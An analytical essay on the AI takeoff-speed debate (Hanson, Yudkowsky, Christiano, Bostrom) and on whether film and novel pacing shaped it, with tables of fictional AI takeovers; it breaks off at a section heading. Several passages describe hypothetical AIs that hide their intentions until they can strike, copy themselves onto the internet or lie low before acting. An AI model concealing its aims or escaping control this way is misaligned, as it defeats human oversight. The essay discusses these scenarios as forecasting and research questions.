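# Whether storytelling pacing shaped intuitions in the AI takeoff-speed debate

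## What is the takeoff-speed disagreement, and how could stories have affected it?

AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Researchers disagree about how long this would take and how much the world would change along the way. In a fast takeoff, also called a hard takeoff or "foom", the transition takes days to months, with little visible upheaval beforehand. In a slow takeoff, which some writers call soft or continuous, weaker AI transforms the world before the strongest systems arrive.

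How fast takeoff will be affects what people should do now. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) that if takeoff is fast, the theory of how to control a powerful AI has to be ready in advance, with no chance to test it. If takeoff is slow, researchers can experiment on weaker systems, and it makes more sense to improve governments' and companies' ability to respond.

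Nobody has seen an AI takeoff, so expectations about one must come from something other than experience, and fiction is an obvious possible source. Some people say the idea of a fast takeoff is persuasive because it resembles a film, while others say it is unpersuasive for the same reason. Others say slow disasters get too little attention because they make dull stories, or are believed too readily because they sound like real life. Judging these claims requires a fairly exact idea of what the two sides believe.

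### Recursive self-improvement

The oldest argument for a fast takeoff comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) spells out the step Good left implicit, that the process can repeat, with each new machine designing its successor. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, and the rapid rise in ability that might follow is called an intelligence explosion.

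Recursive self-improvement might not lead to an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defines recursive self-improvement broadly enough to include cases where AI only speeds up progress by some multiple, or where the gains soon fizzle out. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines an intelligence explosion much more narrowly, as exponential growth in ability that, past a certain point, continues without human help. AI researchers remain divided over whether that will happen.

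### The debate from 2008 to 2021

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated takeoff speed in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools in secret until it can burst out and take over the world. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could produce this kind of mutual improvement, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart lost most of the team's funding in the early 1970s and the group dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users,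 which no single team can supply.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak to count. In his view, the most important factor was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further improvement. Engelbart's tools fed back slowly because they worked through human engineers whose brains stayed the same, and an AI that rewrites itself would not have that limit. Hanson replied that AIs did not seem to have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools, and the two never resolved the disagreement.

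The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate its standard vocabulary in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom measured takeoff by the clock, from human-level AI to superintelligence, and the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6* records the three bands: decades or centuries for slow, months or years for moderate, minutes to days for fast. (Later writers use "fast" more loosely, so that a takeoff of several months often counts.) Bostrom also proposed a simple equation:

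rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to turn effort into improvement. The equation is neutral between the two sides, but it shows where they disagree. Suppose the AI itself supplies most of the effort, so that optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in the same proportion, the two cancel and intelligence grows linearly. Much of the argument since 2008 has been about which of these cases is closer to the truth.

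In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in the essay "Takeoff speeds". His short companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, bases the case on two premises: a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, and a somewhat worse version of a general AI would have almost as big an impact. So the worse version should come first, and its impact should already be enormous. Christiano thought the historical record supported this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

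Christiano thought the best objection to his view was the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are similar, but only humans built spaceships. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas companies will select AI for usefulness from the start and are unlikely to miss such a large gain.

Yudkowsky commented on the essay line by line in September 2021, and Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) records his comments and the conversation that followed. He granted that some earlier system will always look like a precursor in hindsight, just as an almost-critical nuclear pile existed an hour before the first critical one. But he argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect. For example, an AI that could conceal 95% of its intentions would have every reason to keep quiet, while one that could conceal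 all of them would have reason to strike. He added that the evolutionary record at least proves that a modest change to a chimpanzee-like design can open up a huge range of abilities at once.

### Christiano's growth test

To make the disagreement checkable, Christiano proposed defining takeoff speed by world output, the total value of what the global economy produces. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

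Output that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, since (1 + g)⁴ = 2 gives g ≈ 0.19, and output that doubles in one year grows 100%. Alexander put the present doubling time at about 25 years, or just under 3% growth a year. So the slow view predicts several years of growth at more than six times today's pace before the one-year doubling. The definition specifies a "complete" four-year doubling because any one-year doubling also falls within a four-year period in which output at least doubles. Without that word, slow takeoff would be true by definition.

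Yudkowsky instead expected that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". At 5% an economy takes about 14 years to double, so economic statistics would give no warning. Part of his reasoning was that regulators can hold up self-driving cars or new vaccines for years, but an AI trying to cause a catastrophe does not need their approval.

The test can classify a perfectly smooth process as a fast takeoff, as Christiano later conceded in a comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. Suppose AI can do everything humans do, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is 1, then when AI output also reaches 1, the total is 2. A year later it is 1 + 3 = 4, the first one-year doubling. Four years before the two were level, AI output was 1/81 and the total was barely above 1. The economy therefore almost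 doubled in those four years, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference. Tripling is about the fastest AI growth that the test would still count as a slow takeoff. If AI output quadruples each year instead, the total grows by only about half in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so the test counts it as a fast takeoff.

Christiano raised the probability of a fast takeoff, as defined by the growth test, from 30% to 40–50%. Nearly all of that probability was for worlds close to the boundary between fast and slow takeoff, and Christiano's probability of a more abrupt jump had fallen below 10%. The larger number is therefore not a concession to Yudkowsky's picture.

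### Why "slow" misleads

In a section headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress", Christiano argues that if weaker AI is already transforming the economy before superintelligence arrives, then at any moment before that point AI has had more effect than it would in a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky called the phrasing "disingenuous", since people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect large effects to be further in the future. Both points can be true, because Christiano was comparing two routes to superintelligence arriving on the same date, while Yudkowsky was comparing when the two camps expected large effects.

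A slow takeoff would still be fast by ordinary standards. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander described the forecast of Tom Davidson, a researcher who built an economic model of the gradual view. Davidson expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Alexander compared this to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still a bad place to ski. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, similarly noted that even on the "slow" view, the world goes from automated science to something unrecognizable and science-fictional within years. Many sceptics of AI risk expect no takeoff at all, so they don't belong on the slow side.

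The forum writer Raemon objected to the term "slow takeoff" in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024). Raemon had long taken it to mean a takeoff that takes more calendar time, and feared that policymakers would do the same. Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp" as replacements, with "soft" and "hard" as an acceptable older pair. "Smooth" describes the shape of the curve without implying a long wait, although the Everest comparison applies to it too, since a smooth slope can be very steep.

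Much of the confusion comes from conflating three questions: when advanced AI will arrive (timelines), how fast its abilities will grow once it does (takeoff), and how fast a catastrophe would unfold if there were one. Alexander's illustration of a patient AI separates the last two. A hostile system has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best plan is to lie low for a year and then act. The disaster is sudden even though the system's abilities grew steadily. The opposite is also possible. An AI's abilities could leap ahead inside a laboratory, while humans give up control in many small steps over years.

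The growth of AI ability can look different inside a laboratory than outside it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes improvement in what AI can do from its diffusion through the economy. If ability rose quickly and diffusion lagged, outsiders might see very little until companies deployed what they had.

A film in which machines attack overnight depicts a sudden catastrophe, but it may not show how long the machines took to become clever. Someone who calls fast takeoff "the film version" could mean the sudden attack or a rapid growth in intelligence.

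### Where a story could get in

Both sides rely heavily on comparisons. Yudkowsky cites nuclear bombs, the Wright brothers and the chimpanzee, while Christiano cites the Industrial Revolution, chess programs and world output. Alexander used an old joke name for this, "reference class tennis", and noted that there are enough possible comparisons to get whatever result one wants. Because the conclusion depends so much on which comparison is chosen, a story could tilt it by making one comparison come to mind more easily.

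Vivid examples can also displace the arguments they are meant to illustrate. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky sketched an AI that copies itself onto the internet, steals computing power and secretly redesigns itself. He then complained that people tend to treat any such sketch as essential to his whole worldview, and think that the smallest departure from the sketch refutes it.

Story shape could push either view in either direction:

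| | Story shape adds credibility | Story shape adds suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | One decisive moment is easy to picture and remember, so it feels likely. | It resembles a film, so people write it off as fantasy. |
| **Slow takeoff** | Muddle and gradual change feel like real history, so people trust it. | It has no climax, so people find it dull and pass over it. |

The top left box is close to what Bostrom called good-story bias, the tendency to overrate the probability of futures that would make a good story. More than one of the boxes could be true at once, for different audiences or for the same person at different times. That is why Rob Bensinger, who took part in the 2021 discussions, had little patience with this style of argument. According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of one of those discussions, he thought it better to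 work on the physics than to argue about which bias points which way. That is sound advice for someone forecasting AI, but it does not help a historian who wants to know what moved people. Learning what moved them would not show which forecast is right.

The reasons people give publicly for their views on takeoff speed are mostly about technology. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning. On takeoff, ten speakers argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, two that the physical infrastructure takes years to build, and one that bottlenecks would stop an intelligence explosion. These arguments are weak evidence against fiction having had an influence, because someone swayed by a film would be unlikely to cite it and might not know it had swayed them.

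Claims that fast takeoff owes its appeal to stories are easy to find. Blaze Media's *GOD-TIER AI?* described many people in technology as "entranced by a story", and daveshap's *AI Slow vs. Fast Takeoff, Defined* called the original idea "clearly inspired by Skynet", the hostile computer network of the *Terminator* films. Both describe other people's thinking from outside, and a resemblance between the idea and the film cannot show that the film came first or made any difference. An early proponent's own dated account of a book or film that preceded the argument would be much better evidence. So would an experiment in which people randomly given a story of sudden takeover then expected a shorter takeoff than people given a story with the same machine and the same ending spread over years. The comparison story is needed because any tale of dangerous AI might alarm readers without changing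 how fast they expect takeoff to be.

Suspicion of fast takeoff is easier to trace, because people put it in writing. In Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee thought it silly to dismiss such scenarios merely as science fiction, but objected that many of them are oversimplified in the way films are. This is evidence that the resemblance to films plays a part in the argument, but it is harder to tell whether the resemblance caused the doubt or was used afterwards to explain it. A useful experiment would have two groups rate the same forecast, after reminding only one group of a film with the same plot.

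Neglect is the hardest of the four to demonstrate, since people seldom write about what failed to interest them. Low readership would not be enough. Better evidence would be that people who read a dramatic and an undramatic account of equal quality remembered or shared the undramatic one less, or said that it bored them. Christiano's later essay "What failure looks like", which describes a gradual failure, is the natural case to examine.

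In 2021, Yudkowsky came close to claiming that slow takeoff gains trust from its shape as a story. Christiano had written that everyone would probably already be "freaking out" by the time incredibly powerful AI emerged. Yudkowsky thought this reflected the pleasure of imagining a world that finally pays attention, and he pointed to the sluggish official response to Covid as a more realistic model. But he added that he was not commenting on hard versus soft takeoff as such, and he was an opponent of the view he was diagnosing. Evidence for the claim would have to come from people who hold the slow view and say its ordinariness persuaded them, or from readers who rate a forecast as more probable when the same events are told more flatly.

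## Which takeoff view looks more like familiar fiction?

Most claims about story shape assume that one view of takeoff resembles a familiar story and the other does not. Checking this means comparing the timescales in the forecasts with those in actual stories, and a story's length can be measured in more than one way.

### Story time

Story time is the time that passes for a narrative's characters, and discourse time is the time it takes to read or watch the narrative. The critic Gérard Genette distinguished four relations between them, according to the University of Hamburg's *Time*, an entry in a handbook of narrative theory. In a scene, such as actors talking on a stage, the two pass at about the same speed. A summary covers months in a paragraph, and an ellipsis skips them. In a pause, story time stops while the narrator describes something.

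A storyteller can use these tools to cover any span of time. Ohio State University's *Narrative 2*, a chapter of course notes on film, contrasts *Citizen Kane*, which covers seventy years in two hours, with *Bicycle Thieves*, which covers three days in 90 minutes.

Stories told in scenes, though, tend to cover short periods. A scene needs particular people in a particular place, and an audience follows a story more easily when the same few people are there throughout. The events then have to fit within those people's lives, and preferably within a week if they are all in the same building. A turning point also favours a short period, because somebody should be in the room when the machine wakes up. World output doubling over four years, which is Christiano's criterion for a slow takeoff, is too spread out to show in one scene.

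Hollywood films also often build toward a deadline. In *The Classical Hollywood Cinema*, Bordwell, Staiger and Thompson (1985) found at least one explicit deadline in more than three-quarters of a sample of one hundred films from 1917 to 1960. Some deadlines govern a single scene, such as a family's dinner hour. Others govern most of the film, as in *Uncertain Glory* (1944), where the Gestapo will shoot a hundred hostages unless a saboteur surrenders within five days. A deadline makes a story's length seem to come from its events rather than from the storyteller.

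That sample ends before nearly all films about AI. But the psychologist James Cutting's measurements of films point the same way, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Gone with the Rosebud*. Jumps in time become rarer as a film nears its climax, perhaps because of the plot's deadline, so story time moves closer to real time. A takeoff that lasts a weekend fits this pacing very well, while one that lasts a decade needs many jumps in time.

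### How much time fits on a page

Prose fiction has moved in the same direction. In *Why Literary Time is Measured in Minutes* (2018), the literary scholar Ted Underwood measured how much story time passes in about 250 words, a little less than a page. He and two graduate students, Sabrina Lee and Jessica Mercado, divided up ninety novels spanning almost three hundred years. They took sixteen passages from each novel, two from the first 500 words, two from the last 500 words and twelve that a computer picked at random from the middle. For each passage, one of them judged how much time the narration covered. If a character mentioned her childhood in dialogue, they counted only the minute or two she would need to say it. But if the whole passage fell inside a character's long tale, such as the monster's in *Frankenstein*, they counted the time in the tale.

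Early eighteenth-century novels covered several days on a page. By the twentieth century a page covered roughly thirty minutes, a hundredfold drop. Openings and endings make up a quarter of the passages Underwood studied but a much smaller share of a novel, and giving them less weight reduced the drop to seventyfold. Most of the change came before 1900, and the pace levelled off in the early twentieth century. Critics had usually credited the change to modernists such as Proust.

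The judgements are subjective, so the readers' agreement matters. On six novels that all three read, their estimates for the same passage correlated at 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Using GPT-4 to measure the passage of time in fiction* (Underwood 2023) gives the figure as 0.74. The separate curves produced from each reader's estimates across the three centuries correlated at 0.96 to 0.97. Greg Yauney later trained a word-counting model on the labelled passages and ran it on thousands of books. Its estimates for single passages correlated with those of human readers at only 0.35, but it produced the same long trend. This is a useful check on the choice of ninety books, but a weaker one on the readers' notion of time, because the model learned from their labels.

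Underwood suggests that a page covering less time can feel more like action, because the reader sees fingers slipping off the edge of a cliff instead of a summary of an hour or two. Novels with this slower pace also have more dialogue and much more physical description. Biographies show no clear slowing, although Underwood had labelled fewer of them. A biographer can therefore still comfortably cover a year in a page, which a modern novelist usually doesn't do. If this holds more widely, a slow takeoff would read more naturally as history than as a novel.

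Underwood notes that modern novels still commonly span twenty or thirty years, and he warns against estimating a novel's span by multiplying the time on one page by the number of pages. Multiplying fails partly because he averaged the logarithms of the durations, which keeps one passage that spans decades from dominating the average. If ten passages cover 30 minutes each and an eleventh covers ten years, the logarithmic average is about 90 minutes, even though the story lasts ten years.

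At thirty minutes of story time per page, narrating every hour of a one-week takeoff would fill 336 pages, about the length of a novel. Narrating the roughly three years in Davidson's forecast the same way would take more than 52,000 pages, so a novelist would have to summarise nearly all of it.

### Eight fictional takeovers

In all eight works below, machines gain control over people. The first span runs from when people start using the system to when they can no longer overrule it. The second runs from there to the end of the story. Where a work gives no dates, the entry is an estimate based on its events.

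| Work | Activation to dominance | Dominance to ending | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (Roger Williams, novel, written 1994) | Hours or days after its decisive discovery | About six centuries | Two people bring the system down by argument |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (film, 1970) | Days | Weeks, loosely marked | The computer stays in control |
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* (Vernor Vinge, novel, 1992) | Days, with the last leap in under an hour | Months | An ancient device cripples the AI, at huge cost to other worlds |
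| *Terminator 2* (film, 1991) | 25 days | About 32 years | Humans win the war, then try to prevent it |
| *With Folded Hands* (Jack Williamson, story, 1947) | Weeks in one town, decades across many planets | Weeks, loosely marked | Humans end up idle and supervised |
| *R.U.R.* (Karel Čapek, play, 1920) | More than ten years, then a very short revolt | Undated | One human survives |
| *The Evitable Conflict* (Isaac Asimov, story, 1950) | Years, with no dated handover | None: the machines still rule | Apparently benign rule |
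| *The Machine Stops* (E. M. Forster, story, 1909) | Generations, undated | Generations, undated | The Machine breaks down and its inhabitants die |

*Terminator 2* has the most exact chronology. A character explains that Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, learns at a "geometric rate" and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, it starts a nuclear war. This is a fast takeoff by almost anyone's definition. But the plot also depends on the 32 years of war that follow, because if Skynet had killed everyone on the first night, there would be no resistance leader for the heroes to protect. The same speech also describes a slower buildup before 1997, when Skynet's manufacturer becomes the military's biggest computer supplier and its unmanned bombers fly with a perfect record, so commanders come to trust the machines with more and more.

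The takeover in *Colossus* is similarly quick. The American government gives a sealed computer control of its nuclear weapons, and the computer soon detects a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it. The two exchange mathematics, starting with simple arithmetic and soon going beyond anything their designers know. When the two governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles. After that, the film follows a small group of scientists trying to disarm the warheads under constant surveillance, which is much easier to film than the mathematics.

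*A Fire Upon the Deep* and *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* have the shortest takeoffs of the eight. Vinge covers the AI's rise in a prologue and fills the rest of the novel with months of pursuit and war. His AI is an ancient intelligence that human researchers revive, so it does not climb from human level as takeoff forecasts describe. In Williams's novel, an AI discovers how to manipulate matter directly and remakes the world almost at once. Nobody can fight it, and most of the drama concerns what immortality does to people hundreds of years later.

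The slow works mostly skip the gradual loss of control, an omission Genette would call an ellipsis. Forster's story opens when people have already lived inside the Machine for generations. Asimov's opens when the Machines already run the world economy, and its plot is about why such reliable computers keep making small mistakes. Čapek skips ten years between the prologue and the first act, during which robots take over the world's work and human births cease. Even Forster's Machine ends abruptly, when the whole communication system fails at once after years of small faults that people learn to put up with.

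*With Folded Hands* is hard to place in either group. It feels slow because almost nobody fights. People sign over their property to robots whose only purpose is to serve them and keep them from harm. Yet the robots take over the main character's town within weeks. Only their spread between planets takes decades, and an old man recounts that in conversation.

The eight works were chosen to illustrate different paces, so they cannot show how common any pace is in fiction. They do show that a story lasting centuries can include a quick takeover, and that a writer can tell the story of a slow takeover by starting late in it.

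### What surveys of AI films have counted

Finding out how common each pace is would take a systematic sample with elapsed story time recorded for every film. The existing surveys counted other things. Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, come closest in method. They found 113 films about AI through the Internet Movie Database and ran software over the plot synopses that sorted the text into classes by vocabulary. The largest class, with 27% of the classified text, has AI as an antagonist, and its typical words include "shoot", "gun", "run" and "door". Next, with 22%, comes AI as a support to humans, mostly from *Star Wars*. The smallest, with 8%, concerns governments and military institutions. (These are shares of text and not of films, so a long synopsis counts for more.)

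They recorded eleven features of each film, such as the director, budget and box office, but not elapsed story time. The vocabulary classes are not a proxy for it, since *Terminator* is in the largest class and *Colossus* is in the smallest, although both takeovers end within a month.

*How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, from the data newsletter Stat Significant, used a model to classify more than 24,000 film summaries from Wikipedia. AI was the villain about half the time, a share that has barely changed in seventy years. Films usually showed human-like AI arriving either very soon or in the distant future. That concerns timelines rather than takeoff speed, since a film set in 2150 can still have an overnight takeover. The Conversation's *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us* examined more than 50 films and likewise found that fear of AI stayed consistent across the decades, but that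 finding doesn't concern how fast the feared event happens.

A larger count may be feasible. *Estimating Narrative Durations*, by Ocal, Singh and Finlayson, demonstrates a method that extracts a timeline from a text and estimates how long its events take, using more than 400,000 event durations collected from other writing. The method is a proof of concept, and a fair test would also have to separate the machines' rise from the rest of the plot. For now, the belief that films favour fast takeovers rests on people's impressions of well-known films, though those impressions may well be right. RTÉ's review of the Netflix film *Atlas* described AIs breaking their programming and trying to seize the world as the most familiar plot in AI film.

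### Bostrom's good-story bias

If films do favour certain futures, they might distort people's judgement of what is likely. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave this possibility its name. The argument has five steps:

1. Much of what people hear about the future comes from films, television and novels.
2. Suppose this exposure shapes which futures feel plausible and realistic.
3. Fiction mostly contains futures that make good stories.
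4. Those futures will then feel more familiar than the others, and people will overestimate their probability.
5. Anyone who accepts this should raise their probability for boring futures and lower it for dramatic ones.

Bostrom illustrated the argument by asking when the reader last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without another civilization taking its place. Such an event may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes defeat an invasion of monsters or robot warriors, but it would not be much fun to watch. In this example, people underrate the sudden event and overrate the long war. Readers who know only the phrase "good-story bias" could easily assume the opposite, that the bias counts against anything sudden.

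Elsewhere in the 2002 paper, Bostrom takes something very like a fast takeoff seriously but regards the robot war as a media cliché. In a footnote, he calls the probability of extermination in a conventional war with robots of roughly human ability "extremely small" and notes that the idea is common in the mass media. But "badly programmed superintelligence" is fourth on his list of ways humanity could go extinct, which he ranked roughly by probability. He also describes an uploaded human mind that recursively improves itself. If this runaway process is sudden, the upload could become superhuman while everyone else stays at about human level.

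However, Bostrom's dull case does not quite describe a fast takeoff, because it excludes any replacement for humanity, and a hostile AI that wiped out humanity would take its place. The Alignment Forum's entry on the bias describes a slightly different case, in which a disaster quickly kills all *sentient* life. That could include a takeover by machines that feel nothing.

A slow disaster can be boring too. Bostrom's "whimpers" include the gradual erosion of human values through evolutionary competition, which could take a very long time and would make an even worse film than sudden extinction. The argument is therefore a reason to assign more probability to sudden, unannounced disasters and to very gradual ones, and less to the fights in between. It can't be used to decide whether fast or slow takeoff is more likely.

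The strength of the argument depends on its second step, which Bostrom introduces with the word "suppose" and does not support with an experiment. He phrases the section's heading, "Psychological biases?", as a question. He also describes the evidence on how people estimate risks as ambiguous, and warns that even firm evidence about personal risks might not apply to extinction.

The third step has more support. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, reviewed two centuries of fiction about catastrophe and concluded that writers had favoured disasters that readers would find engaging over the most plausible ones. Their history does include extinction stories. In Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville's *The Last Man* (1805), humanity dwindles through infertility, and in Mary Shelley's novel of the same name (1826), a plague leaves one survivor. Bostrom's own exceptions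 to the happy ending are *Dr. Strangelove* and *On the Beach*, in which fallout drifts slowly towards the last people alive, in Australia. These exceptions fit the argument quite well, because each gives the characters time to see the end coming. Beard and Torres also mention Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men*, which follows eighteen successive human species over two billion years, so fiction can be slow when an author does without a hero.

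### Six features of the film plot

The comparison below uses six features of the familiar plot, because a single scale from dramatic to dull is too coarse. Some of these features overlap with the film conventions that Timothy B. Lee complains about. The comparison assumes that the fast takeoff goes badly, although a fast takeoff could also go well. It also separates slow takeoff from gradual failure, a catastrophe that builds up through many small losses of control, because a slow takeoff might end in gradual failure, a sudden disaster or no disaster.

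| Feature | Familiar film plot | Fast takeoff that goes badly | Slow takeoff | Gradual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden awakening | Yes, often at a precise moment | A sudden leap in ability | No | No |
| Single villain | Usually | Usually one system, without malice | Many systems | None |
| Lone inventor | Often | One project, perhaps a large one | A whole industry | A whole industry |
| Visible struggle | Yes, for most of the running time | Little or none | Possibly a great deal | Scattered, with no decisive contest |
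| Warning | Yes, though characters ignore it | Little | Years of visible change | Many small signs |
| Human victory | Often | No | Open | No |

Fast takeoff most resembles film in the awakening, when a normal world changes within a very short time. But films usually show a machine becoming conscious, while the theory requires only that it become more capable. In *Terminator 2*, the machine learns rapidly for 25 days, which is close to the theory, and then becomes self-aware.

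Fast takeoff also tends to produce a single dominant system, since the leader pulls away before anyone else can catch up. That system makes an odd villain. In one of Bostrom's examples, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The story has nobody to hate. Stat Significant similarly complained that the villain of *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*, an all-knowing program without a body, lacked charisma and was uninteresting next to the human villain of *Die Hard*. This is only one viewer's opinion, but it suggests why film-makers so often give an AI a face and a gun.

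The lone inventor is the feature of fiction with the best statistics. Researchers at the University of Cambridge argue that films such as *Iron Man* and *Ex Machina* encourage people to see AI as the product of lone male geniuses. Their study, *Who makes AI?*, covers the 142 most influential films featuring AI between 1920 and 2020, and found 116 AI researchers across 86 of them. If each of the 86 films has at least one researcher, the other 30 researchers can appear in at most 30 films, so at least 56 films have exactly one. This would not follow if the study counted a character who returns in sequels only once. A fast takeoff does not need a lone inventor. The theory requires only that one project get far enough ahead, and Hanson's imaginary UberTool was a company.

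The resemblance breaks down when it comes to struggle. Films spend most of their length on a fight, but an extreme fast takeoff has none. In Yudkowsky's picture, everyone is dead within seconds. Even the less extreme version, in which the AI hides its abilities until it can act safely, has no prolonged struggle. These scenarios also give no warning, and an audience can feel suspense only if it knows that something is coming.

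Humans win less often in AI stories than people may suppose. Among the eight works above, people defeat or undo the machines in three: *Terminator 2*, *A Fire Upon the Deep* and *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*. In *The Machine Stops* the Machine fails by itself, and in the other four the machines win or stay in charge. A different eight would give a different count, but AI stories clearly can end unhappily.

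On this comparison, fast takeoff has the film's awakening and its single machine but lacks its struggle, and gradual failure lacks all three. However, the struggle is missing mainly from the fastest takeoffs. A takeoff of several months would leave people time to notice, argue and try to shut the machine down, which is roughly what happens in *Colossus*. Slow takeoff without gradual failure could have more struggle than any other version, with accidents, strikes, court cases and rival governments over many years, though it would resemble a long political drama more than *Terminator*.

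Popular film has also shown gradual failure. In Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008), humans have lived for seven hundred years on a spaceship where machines do everything for them, and they have grown too comfortable to walk. Like Forster's story, the film opens after the decline. Apparently because the decline alone was not enough of a plot, the film adds an autopilot that refuses to let the ship return to Earth, a fight on the bridge and a human victory.

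"It looks like Hollywood" does not cleanly fit either view. The phrase fits a fast takeoff if it refers to the overnight change, but not if it refers to the war. Gradual failure is further from the usual plot, but it still resembles a familiar film, *WALL-E*, which grossed more than half a billion dollars.

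## Has fast takeoff been dismissed because it looks like a film?

Critics of fast takeoff often mention films and science fiction. Some call the idea science fiction and give no further argument. Others argue that the scenario leaves out the same complications that film-makers leave out. Many give only technological or economic reasons, even when they mention a film.

A rough test of a critique of fast takeoff is to delete every mention of fiction and see what argument remains. If nothing remains, the critique rested entirely on the resemblance. The test covers only what people published, so it cannot show what first made them doubtful. The journalist Dylan Matthews has admitted that the risk from AI first felt like fantasy to him, and someone with the same first reaction could go on to write a purely technical critique.

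### Bare dismissal

WNYC's January 2015 radio commentary *The Ethics Of The 'Singularity'* includes the sentence "The singularity is science fiction," using a popular name for the point at which self-improving machines leave humans behind. On its own, the sentence could mean that the idea is impossible, unlikely or merely familiar from novels.

Other remarks that seem just as unsupported do come with a reason. The economist Bryan Caplan, quoted by Econlib, called "Terminator scenarios" in which AI turns on mankind "just paranoid", arguing that people design AI to serve its creators, as they bred domestic animals to do. His argument does not depend on the film. It is a reason to doubt that AI would be hostile, but it has no bearing on how fast AI would improve.

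The philosopher Daniel Dennett relied more on the shape of the story. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he wrote that the idea has the marks of an urban legend, with a little scientific plausibility and "a deliciously shudder-inducing punch line". This explains why the idea might spread even if it were false, which makes its popularity among clever people weaker evidence for it, but it does not make the idea less likely. The rest of the essay is mostly about priorities. Dennett thought a nearer danger deserved the attention, because people are gradually handing control to machines that cannot think, in steps that each make sense. For instance, a doctor who overrules a more reliable diagnostic system risks a malpractice suit.

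### Brooks and the unchanged world

The best-known version of the film comparison comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017) lists seven mistakes behind forecasts he considered hysterical, the sixth of which he called "Hollywood scenarios".

In many science fiction films, the world is just as it is today except for one new thing. Brooks thought this made sense for an alien landing, because aliens need no preparation on Earth. It makes less sense for a technology, since many technologies develop at the same time. In *Bicentennial Man*, a man reads a printed newspaper at breakfast while a humanoid robot waits on him. In *Blade Runner*, a detective uses a coin-operated pay phone to call a robot that is almost indistinguishable from a human. The film-makers imagined one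 enormous advance and changed very little around it. (The *Terminator* films have an excuse, because their robot arrives from the future.)

Brooks accused pessimists about AI of the same failure of imagination. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence will already have built many lesser intelligences, which will have changed the world and given people plenty of experience, so "we will not suddenly be surprised" by the superintelligence. He joked that somewhat less belligerent machines will come before the evil ones, really grumpy ones before those, and merely annoying ones before those.

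Brooks uses the films, with their newspaper and pay phone, only to illustrate the mistake, and his argument is complete without them. He called Hollywood scenarios "a great rhetorical device for arguments". The argument is close to the premise Christiano used a year later, that a worse version of something comes before a better one.

The weak step is the inference that people with experience of earlier AIs won't be surprised by later ones. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make*, a sympathetic summary of the essay, gives climate change as a counterexample, since most of it happens out of sight until the damage is everywhere. The joke about grumpy machines also depends on machines showing hostility in proportion to their ability. Yudkowsky's hypothetical AI, which can conceal all its intentions, would seem helpful until it struck, however many other AIs people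 had already met.

Brooks listed the predictions that each mistake distorts. Under "Hollywood scenarios" he listed AI with misaligned values and evil AI, but not the singularity. His main argument against the singularity was that people trust exponential growth too much. Between 2003 and 2007, the storage in a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 to 160 gigabytes. Ten more years of doubling would have given about 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone of 2017 had 256, because customers already had room for all their music. He also wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, which stopped being true long ago.

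His last argument was about deployment. In 2017, the launch system for American land-based nuclear missiles still used eight-inch floppy disks, and new factories ran on a type of controller introduced in 1968. Equipment like this would slow the spread of AI through industry, but it would have much less effect on improvement inside a laboratory, where a fast takeoff would begin.

### Lee's objections without the films

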